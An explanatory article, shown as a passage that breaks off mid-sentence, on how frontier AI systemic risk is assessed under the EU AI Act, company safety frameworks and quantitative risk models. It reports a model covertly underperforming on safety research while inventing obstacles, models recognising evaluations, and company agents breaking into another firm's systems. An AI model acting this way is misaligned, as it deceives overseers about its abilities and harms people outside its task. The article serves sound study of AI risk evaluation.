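# Systemic-risk assessment for advanced AI models: its methods and how it differs from incident review

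## What systemic risk means for AI models

Systemic-risk assessment is the practice of judging, before anything has gone wrong, how likely an advanced AI model is to cause large-scale harm and how severe that harm would be. In an incident review, investigators try to establish why something went wrong and how to keep it from happening again. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long done both. For AI, the work is only a few years old, and the people who do it disagree about how much they can learn from a test or an accident.

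These are general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They can do many tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The same model may write software for a bank and answer patients' questions in a clinic's app, so its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it.

Much of the vocabulary of systemic risk comes from the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. American companies and lawmakers more often write of "catastrophic" risk, and usually mean something narrower. The Act's *Article 3* defines risk as the probability that a harm occurs, combined with its severity.

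Probability and severity can be combined in different ways, the simplest being to multiply them. Suppose one fault has a one-in-ten chance each year of causing €1 million of damage, and another has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing €1 billion. Both have an expected loss of €100,000 a year, yet few people would treat them alike. Over ten years, the million-euro loss has about a two-in-three chance of happening at least once, so a firm can insure against it and learn from it when it happens. The billion-euro loss has about a one-in-a-thousand chance over the same period, so the firm will almost certainly have no experience of it to learn from, and may not survive if it happens. Most of what people call systemic risk from AI is closer to the second case.

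### The definition, phrase by phrase

Article 3(65) of the Act packs the definition of systemic risk into one long sentence, and each part of it does some work.

The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve. Writing a convincing phishing email was once a frontier ability, but many models can now do it. The risk is therefore no longer specific to the frontier, though it may be larger in total than ever. The European Commission accepts in its published answers on the Act that which models count may change as the state of the art advances and society adapts. Adaptation is a fair reason to stop counting phishing, since filters and habits catch up. It is a weaker reason to stop counting help with growing a pathogen,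 since a population does not become immune when more models can provide that help.

The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market. This is an odd test for a biological attack, but the Act is market legislation and ties its duties to the market for AI products. A risk can pass the test because of the models' reach, since a model with hundreds of millions of users can matter even if its effect on each of them is modest. It can also pass because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because reasonably foreseeable effects count, forward-looking assessment is a legal matter, and a provider (the Act's term for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) cannot dismiss a risk on the grounds that it has not yet caused harm.

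Finally, the effects must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the provider through the firms that build on its model to the people who use their products. If a thousand products are built on one model, a flaw in that model is present in all of them at once, whereas a flaw in one hospital's booking software affects only that hospital.

The legislators gave examples of systemic risk in the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, models that copy themselves or train other models, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. It also lists harmful bias and the spread of false content, so the term covers much more than the disasters that dominate public argument.

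### Which models carry the presumption

This definition is too broad to apply to every model on the market, so the Act also sets a computing threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). The count includes the main training run and other work meant to make the model more capable, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning.

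Training compute is used as a stand-in for a model's ability. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls it one of the relevant approximations, and the research group Epoch AI considers it a useful proxy because models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks. It is also practical, because a developer can count operations before anyone has worked out what the model can do. The same recital acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of abilities better once it is on the market and in use.

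A provider whose model crosses the threshold can contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. In doing so, it considers factors such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access.

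Most specialists think the 10^25 threshold is out of date. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, listed GPT-4, a 2023 model, among those above it. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice wrote, in a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would face these duties, and that the threshold might soon no longer identify only the most advanced models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had asked for an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. In July, legislators amended the Act through the European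 Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) but left the threshold and the definition of systemic risk unchanged.

A fixed threshold of 10^25 operations can also miss dangerous models, because developers can reach a given level of ability with fewer operations as training methods improve. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. In the meantime, the Commission can designate such a model individually, but someone has to notice the model first.

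### Four risks that providers always assess

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues as part of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, sets out the steps for assessing systemic risk, from identifying risks to deciding whether they are acceptable. Signatories must assess four specified risks for every model the chapter covers, whatever other risks they identify.

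- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** The model helps to bring about an attack or an accident with such materials, either by making it much easier for malicious people to get started or by making the result much worse.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, for instance by finding software flaws automatically and writing the code to exploit them.
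- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Among the possible origins are goals that differ from what its developers intended, deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model strategically distorts what people believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, and the targets are either large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

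The weapons and cyber entries rest on the same two questions, whether the model lets more people attempt harm and whether it lets those who try do more damage. Both compare a world with the model to a world without it, a difference that evaluators call uplift. Neither question fits loss of control very well, because there the trouble may start with the model's own behaviour and involve no malicious user. Manipulation is the hardest of the four risks to tie to an event, because a gradual shift in what millions of people believe, unlike a poisoning, may have no date or place.

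### What makes other risks systemic

For risks outside those four, a provider has to decide for itself which are systemic. The Code tells it to consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, with examples including privacy, economic security, concentration of power and animal welfare. Appendix 1.2 lists the characteristics to use in deciding which of these risks are systemic.

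Three of these traits are essential, and they repeat the Act's definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale. Six more are contributing traits. A risk looks more systemic if it grows with a model's capability or with its reach. The remaining four describe how the harm would unfold:

- It is fast, and may outrun attempts to contain it.
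- It cascades, setting off other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- It is hard or impossible to reverse, or would take extraordinary effort to repair.
- It is asymmetric, meaning that a few people or events can cause damage out of all proportion to their number.

An engineered epidemic would have all of these traits. It would spread before doctors recognised it and overload hospitals, then everything else that depends on healthy staff. Nobody could undo the deaths, and a handful of people could start it. Damage to public mental health from heavy chatbot use, which is also among the Code's examples, has only some of them. That risk grows with reach and some of the harm may be lasting, but it develops slowly and would not be set off by a small group. The Code gives no rule for how many of the six traits a risk needs to count as systemic, or how to weigh them. It asks signatories to interpret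 the appendix, in cases of doubt, in light of the probability and severity of harm, but two careful providers could still reach different conclusions about the same risk.

The speed and irreversibility of a harm matter for how its risk is assessed, as well as for how it is classified. People can learn from accidents only if the accidents are survivable and there is time between them. When a harm is both fast and permanent, there may be no later chance to apply the lesson.

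### The older meaning in finance

Economists used the phrase "systemic risk" long before anyone applied it to AI. They use it to mean the risk that a whole system fails through the links between its parts. For example, when one bank fails, the banks that lent to it take losses and sell assets to raise cash. Prices fall, and institutions that had no dealings with the failed bank get into trouble too. Each bank might have looked sound on its own, because the danger came from what the banks owed one another.

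In a 2025 case that Amazon brought against the Commission, the EU's General Court, whose rulings can be appealed to the higher Court of Justice, declined to apply that meaning to online platforms. The court was interpreting "systemic risks" in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for large platforms. Palumbo, in *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, reads the judgment as treating these as large-scale risks to society and rejecting the analogy with financial regulation. The AI Act is a different statute, but it uses the same phrase, and its definition also depends on the scale of the effects.

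A financial supervisor examines the connections between firms, for instance by simulating a shock to many banks at once, whereas a provider under the AI Act examines its own model and asks what could follow from it. The Code leaves some room for the financial idea, since it includes cascades among the contributing traits and interactions with other AI systems among the possible sources of risk. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, brought the two senses together in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models* (June 2026). It concluded that defence by single organisations would not be enough against these cyber risks.

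### From capability to harm

People who argue about AI risk often use "capability", "hazard", "incident" and "harm" interchangeably, which causes many of their disagreements. A hypothetical example shows how the terms differ.

A **capability** is something a model can do, such as finding an unknown flaw in the software that runs water pumps and writing code to exploit it. Testers can measure a capability in a sealed laboratory, and it causes no harm by itself.

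Suppose a company runs the model as an agent, a program that pursues a goal through many steps without a person approving each one. The agent has an open internet connection, nobody watches it closely, and several water utilities still use the flawed software. This situation is a **hazard**, meaning a state of affairs that could cause harm. The term comes from safety engineering, and neither the Act nor the Code defines it. The nearest term in the Code is "systemic risk source", which covers a model's capabilities, its tendencies, the tools and access it has, and the conditions around it. The hazard here depends on several of these at once. Patching the software or cutting the agent's internet connection would reduce the hazard without changing the model's capabilities.

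Samwald and colleagues define a **near miss** as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. For example, an AI agent might enter a utility's control network, and an operator might notice and disconnect it before any pump stops. Calling this a near miss requires a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. If the agent was only reading files and had no route to the pumps, someone could reasonably deny that it was a near miss.

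If, on another night, nobody notices and the water pumps stop, that is an **incident** in the everyday sense. Whether it is a **serious incident** under the Act depends on what it leads to, directly or indirectly. The European Commission's text lists four outcomes that qualify: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If the water is back by morning and everyone is well, the event may not qualify, because the disruption was reversible. It would qualify if a dialysis patient died because the clinic had no water.

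The death is the **harm**. One incident can cause many harms, and some harms, like the slow shift in public belief described above, may occur without an identifiable incident. Risk is an estimate, made at any point before the end of this sequence, of how likely the remaining steps are and how bad the result would be.

A forward-looking assessor therefore starts from a possible event, the town without water, and asks what would have to be true for a given model to cause it, while an incident reviewer starts from an event that has happened, the intrusion in the control network, and asks what allowed it. Much of the disagreement over method is about which approach is better for understanding rare, large harms. Some evaluators and companies rely on testing what a model can do against thresholds set in advance. Risk modellers think a test score means little until someone has traced the path from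 capability to harm and quantified each step. Others hold that incidents and near misses are the strongest evidence available, and want investigators to collect and study them as aviation does. The EU's legislators and the Code's drafters have tried to combine all of these approaches in law.

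## Testing a model's capabilities against set thresholds

Most of the leading developers start by testing what a new model can do in a few dangerous fields, and they promise to add safeguards, or to stop, once its abilities reach a set level. That level is called a capability threshold, and each company publishes its thresholds in a safety framework. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, when the risk-management group SaferAI reviewed them all. The review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), describes the ideal version of this promise as an if-then rule. If a measurable sign of danger reaches a set value, the company must strengthen its safeguards to match, or pause if it cannot.

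### Choosing the threat and the threshold

A company first decides which dangers to test for. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July covers four: help with making known chemical or biological weapons, help with inventing new ones, sabotage by AI systems whose goals differ from what their developers intended, and the automation of research, especially AI research. OpenAI's list is biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The blog rud.is (2026) noted that offensive hacking has no threshold or chapter in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, yet accounted for more of the changes in the report than any other topic.

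For each threat, the company then describes the level of ability it considers dangerous. A system meets Anthropic's threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reproduces OpenAI's 2025 text, which sets the High threshold for biology and chemistry at a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework its foundation, and in August the company announced that it would revise it.

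Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reached the first level for weapons if it gave people with low to medium resources enough help, in a set of reference scenarios, to add expected harm on a severe scale. With version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April (Google DeepMind, 2026), the company added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains, according to a web page that it has since updated (Google DeepMind, 2025).

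All three thresholds concern uplift, so the results depend heavily on the baseline, the world without the model that a company chooses for comparison. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. If the baseline were today's internet, including chatbots, each new model would add only a little, and the industry could gradually reach a dangerous level of capability without any single model crossing a threshold.

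### From threshold to test

These definitions contain no numbers, and words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" are too vague to specify a test. Evaluators have to turn the definitions into tasks and then get the model to do its best on them, which they call elicitation. They can ask the model to reason step by step before it answers, or let it try several times and keep the best attempt. A criminal using a chatbot can also retry, and if a model succeeds on one attempt in twenty, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 40%.

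Poor elicitation, meaning a failure to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, makes the model look safer than it is. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked two basic elicitation techniques, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that only seven of the twelve company policies covered elicitation.

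The quickest tests are question sets on subjects such as laboratory troubleshooting. A model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, but a good score shows knowledge more than the ability to carry out a plan. In agent tasks, evaluators give the model a computer, some tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice network, and check whether it succeeds. In red-teaming, people or other models attack the system, often to find prompts that get past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system that the company built. The company compared the system's findings with those from the public bounties it had run on its biological-weapons filters between April and September. In October it marked as complete its goal of matching or beating the hundreds of bounty participants.

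Human uplift studies match the wording of the thresholds most closely because they measure people's performance. Researchers give some participants a model and others only the internet, then compare how far each group gets. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to these two groups in the summer of 2025. The participants worked in a physical laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the work of rebuilding a virus. In the group with AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

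That is about four people against five, too few to support much of a conclusion about the whole sequence. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 69% succeeded against 55%, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (less likely to succeed) to 2.62. Models of that generation already scored well on written biology tests, so the trial is good evidence that test scores can overstate how much a model helps in practice. It is weak evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026, and a study of this kind takes months to repeat.

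### Margins and decisions

A test covers a model at one moment, but the developer may train the model further and users find better ways to prompt it. Evaluators therefore try to set the warning threshold some distance below the real danger level. Anthropic's first policy called for a margin wide enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, Anthropic conceded that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict a margin with confidence.

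The pace of progress gives a rough idea of how large the margin has to be. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that models' time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. At that rate, the time horizon roughly triples in six months, so if a company tests twice a year and leaves a twofold margin, its models could cross the threshold between tests.

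After testing, the company must decide what to do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders makes recommendations, and OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the model's risks. At the Critical level, safeguards must be in place during development, regardless of release plans. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve if the decision rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose the same dangers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by Frontier Risk, describes Google DeepMind's framework as an improvement that still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

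In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response. From 7 August, the company monitored every use of Astra that involved tools, which took about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also required its strictest security for work involving the model, which left many Astra workloads on hold until they could move to safer environments. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. The threshold was only part of the reason for the pause. OpenAI's agents had also broken into another company's systems in July, and outsiders cannot tell which contributed more.

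### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

The original version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The policy grouped the required safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which loosely resemble the containment levels of biology laboratories.

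The third version, which Anthropic (2026) introduced on 24 February 2026, replaced that approach. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it states that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also stopped specifying tests and safeguards far in advance. Instead, a developer that reaches a threshold should make a "strong argument" that its models will not cause the harm in question. In return, Anthropic promised a public risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

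Anthropic still promises to delay in one case. If it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company with admitting the change openly, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on and made it harder to trust any laboratory's commitments.

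The company can still choose to pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November its chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. A voluntary pause may protect people as well as one required by a rule. But outsiders could check the company's conduct against the old policy and complain if a pause was due, and it is much harder to hold a company to a decision it has left to its own judgement.

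### Safety cases

The "strong argument" is close to what safety engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. A test result can be part of a safety case but cannot replace it, because somebody still has to explain why that result makes harm unlikely. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three common lines of argument for AI. An inability argument is that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. A control argument is that monitoring and restrictions would prevent the harm even if the model can do it. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

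Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes several numbered claims about sabotage, including that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that company safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment that remains. Anthropic then lists ways its argument could fail. It also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment. This is in slight tension with Anthropic's policy, which advises that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, analysts should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

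Developers usually write a safety case when testing can no longer show that a model is harmless. Google DeepMind requires its governance body to approve one before broad release, according to the document-tracking site ConductAtlas. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Crossing it would have required a written case. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, because it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that the model had crossed the threshold. The inability argument is enough for weak models, so the case can be short, but developers of stronger models have to rely on control and alignment arguments, for which the evidence is much less settled.

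### Why developers start from capability

Capability tests are useful mainly because they produce evidence before anyone is hurt. A developer can run them during training, as OpenAI did with Astra, and can still decide not to release the model. Evaluators can repeat a test on each new model under the same conditions and compare the results, and an outside body can rerun it to check the company's work. The tests do not require predicting which criminal will use the model or when. Waiting for accidents has none of these advantages, and the first accident may be too severe to recover from.

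Setting thresholds in advance also makes it harder for a company to explain away a dangerous result. Managers who see a dangerous score a week before a launch have a strong incentive to dismiss it. If they wrote down a year earlier what score would worry them, they at least have to explain in public why they changed their minds.

### When the tests run out

A test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. According to rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated AI research had reached that point by August 2026. METR's November report describes a similar problem. Public models complete tasks of up to 27 hours on its new, harder set, and usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation. Writing a task that takes an expert a week, and paying experts to attempt it for comparison, is slow and expensive, and the task may soon be out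 of date because capability is doubling every few months.

Evaluators then rely on less direct evidence, which is difficult to do for thresholds such as the one for automated AI research. Anthropic counts one part of that threshold as met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, and if automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial share of the increase. Progress compounds, so doubling the rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain, and a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain. No question set measures this part of the threshold, because it concerns how fast a company's research is moving and how much of the speed comes from AI.

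Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a staff survey. In May, METR (2026) objected that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers, and that the company had counted one missing response as negative. In the autumn, METR investigated for 11 weeks with wide access to Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main figure, which is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on a combined index of benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval includes the threshold of 2, so Anthropic could be just short of it or well past it. METR was more confident that AI had caused most of the acceleration.

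METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had written, in a document dated one day before the investor statement, that its newest model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". He points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research. Readers can do little to check either statement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent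 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Supporters of thresholds can reasonably reply that if a company cannot show that a model is below a threshold, it can act as though the model has crossed it, as OpenAI did with Astra when the evidence was still preliminary. Companies that follow this policy err on the side of caution when a test is saturated. But the policy is expensive, and as tests saturate in more fields, every new model will need the heaviest safeguards and the thresholds will no longer distinguish between models.

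### Models that recognise a test or hold back

Evaluators usually assume that a model will behave after a test much as it did during it. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus for investors, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, that its models' possible awareness of evaluations is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model that recognises a test may behave well only while its honesty is being tested, or perform below its ability when the test is for dangerous capabilities.

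In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI described a real case of underperformance. After staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, researchers gave it matched coding tasks. It completed about 16% of the graded items when researchers described the work as research into making models more capable, and about 10% when they described it as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with ethical doubts about the work, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

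These results show that a model can score more than a third lower on equivalent work because someone describes the work differently, and give no sign that it is holding back. If that happened on a test of dangerous skills, the developer would mistake the low score for a lack of ability. These were research tasks, not tests of weapons knowledge, so they do not prove that any developer has misjudged a dangerous ability.

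Evaluators can partly guard against a model holding back by presenting a task in several ways and taking the highest score, as OpenAI's method suggests. They can also train the model on the task and check whether its performance improves suspiciously fast. Both methods fail if the model holds back under every description and throughout the training, and Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more widespread than the company believes. It is safest to treat a capability score as the minimum the model can do, so a high score is good evidence that the model has crossed a threshold, while a low score is weaker evidence that it has not.

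### Capability as a source of risk

Even a perfect test would measure only one of the factors that determine risk. A model that can break into water pumps gets the same score whether it sits in a sealed laboratory or runs online as an unsupervised agent. As the biology trial showed, a person using a model may also achieve much less than one would expect from the model's score. Risk modellers' central complaint is that crossing a threshold shows that a source of risk is present, but not how large the risk is. To learn that, somebody has to estimate how often people would try to cause the harm, how often they would succeed and how much damage would follow.

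Developers reply that crossing a threshold is meant to prompt a closer look. OpenAI writes that it evaluates how likely severe harm is in actual deployment, taking its safeguards into account, and Anthropic's risk reports cover the risk that remains after its safeguards. But Anthropic expresses the result in words rather than numbers. In its August report, it raised the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and readers can't tell whether "low" means one chance in a thousand or one in a million. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the practices emerging at AI developers often fit badly with established risk management, in which an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before it analyses its risks.

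In SaferAI's review, Stelling and colleagues rated the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, taken from a proposal that adapts practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The reviewers assessed risk modelling as part of risk identification, where the median was 16%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion in that category would have scored only 47%.

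The scoring criteria are demanding, and three of the reviewers helped design them. The reviewers scored whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is, and they finished before Anthropic and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks in 2026. They also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their most revealing result concerns risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company is prepared to accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining it. Readers can learn from the frameworks which capabilities would make a company act, but not how much risk it would accept after acting.

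## Modelling the path from capability to harm and putting numbers on it

SaferAI's reviewers found a gap in the companies' frameworks, which risk modellers want to fill by estimating how much harm to expect. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, not its result. They divide the modelling into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a source of risk to a harm, and risk estimation, which works out how likely those steps are and how bad the harm would be.

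One reason to estimate harm in numbers is to judge whether safeguards are good enough. Suppose a company's model crosses a threshold for hacking, and the company adds filters to block malicious requests. To judge the filters, the company needs to know how much damage attackers would do with and without them, and a capability threshold provides neither figure. SaferAI's modellers make this argument in a forum post, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. They add that a company can easily reinterpret a threshold written in words when it becomes inconvenient.

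Numerical forecasts are also easier to prove wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that AI will multiply the damage from cyberattacks by ten. If yearly losses hardly change, the forecasters have to revisit their estimates, whereas a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase damage could fit almost any figures. This check works for cybercrime, which causes losses every year. It is much weaker for an engineered pandemic, because most people would expect a year without one anyway, though the lack of recent biological attacks does put an upper limit on the estimates.

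Regulators can use such numbers to set safety limits, as they do in aviation. US rules require that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely happen less than once per billion flight hours. One aircraft flying without a break would take about 114,000 years to reach that total. A manufacturer can't show that it meets this limit by waiting for crashes, so engineers estimate how often each part fails and use those rates to calculate how often such failures would happen.

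### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Engineers developed two of the modellers' main tools for use on machines. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the tools' first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

A fault tree starts with the unwanted outcome and works backwards to its causes. In the earlier example of the town without water, the pumps stop only if an intruder reaches the controls and the operators fail to intervene, so the modeller multiplies the two probabilities. The intruder might reach the controls through a software flaw or a stolen password. If these succeed independently, with chances of 0.2 and 0.1, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 0.28.

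An event tree starts with the first event and works forwards. For example, after an intruder gets in, the alarm either sounds or doesn't, and if it sounds, the operator either acts in time or doesn't. If the alarm works nine times in ten, and the operator then acts in time nine times in ten, 81% of intrusions end harmlessly. The modeller then traces what could happen in the other 19%.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a probability for each of its possible states, and each arrow shows that one variable affects the probabilities of another. For instance, an attacker's skill affects the chance of success at every step of an attack. A simple tree tends to treat the steps as independent, whereas a network can include skill as a variable and connect it to every step. When new evidence arrives about one variable, a computer recalculates the probabilities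 of the others.

### SaferAI's six steps

The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues compares two leading proposals for modelling AI risk, one of them from SaferAI. Murray and colleagues set out the SaferAI method in December 2025 and tested it on cyberattacks in a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

The modellers begin by choosing risk scenarios. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack, and their example categories allow 560 combinations. The team removed unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, along with near-duplicates and cases where they expected AI to give attackers little help. Nine scenarios remained, ranging from amateurs sending phishing emails to state espionage. In two pairs, the scenarios differ only in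 the size of the target, so that the team could see whether AI lets attackers take on larger victims. The selection favours attacks that have happened before. The modellers defend this for a 12-month forecast, but it would miss an AI agent that attacks on its own initiative.

The second step is to break each scenario into four factors that somebody can estimate: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The team then divides the probability of success into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. They keep a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. Finer stages are easier to match to tests, but they leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall judgement. If two experts picture different routes when they estimate the stages,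 their combined answer may not describe any attack that could happen.

The next step is to estimate the baseline, which is the risk from the same attackers without useful AI. The team drew on case studies and on figures from the police, government agencies and security firms, mostly from the two or three years before the study. The figures are incomplete because criminals publish little about their failures and victims often keep quiet. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities that one expert had to review, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, although the test involved only one person.

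Fourth, the modellers look for key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of what an AI system can do. They chose benchmarks over human uplift studies, which are expensive and soon out of date, and over AI incident reports, which are still too scarce for this purpose. From about two dozen benchmarks, they picked two. Cybench has 40 security puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for a model to find, exploit or fix. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, which matters a great deal in phishing.

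In the fifth step, experts estimate how much AI adds to the risk. For each factor, the team shows the experts a benchmark task and asks them to suppose it is the hardest one a model can reliably solve. The team then asks how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to complete a given stage of the attack. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the team joins the answers into a curve. When a new model comes out, evaluators can run the benchmark and read the estimated risk off the curve without consulting the experts again.

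This is a form of expert elicitation, and the procedure matters because experts tend to be overconfident. Each expert first makes estimates alone and gives reasons. Professional forecasters then lead a group discussion of the estimates, the experts revise their answers privately, and the team combines the revised estimates. One scenario takes up to a month of part-time work, so the team also tried having a language model simulate the experts.

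Finally, the modellers combine the factors. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

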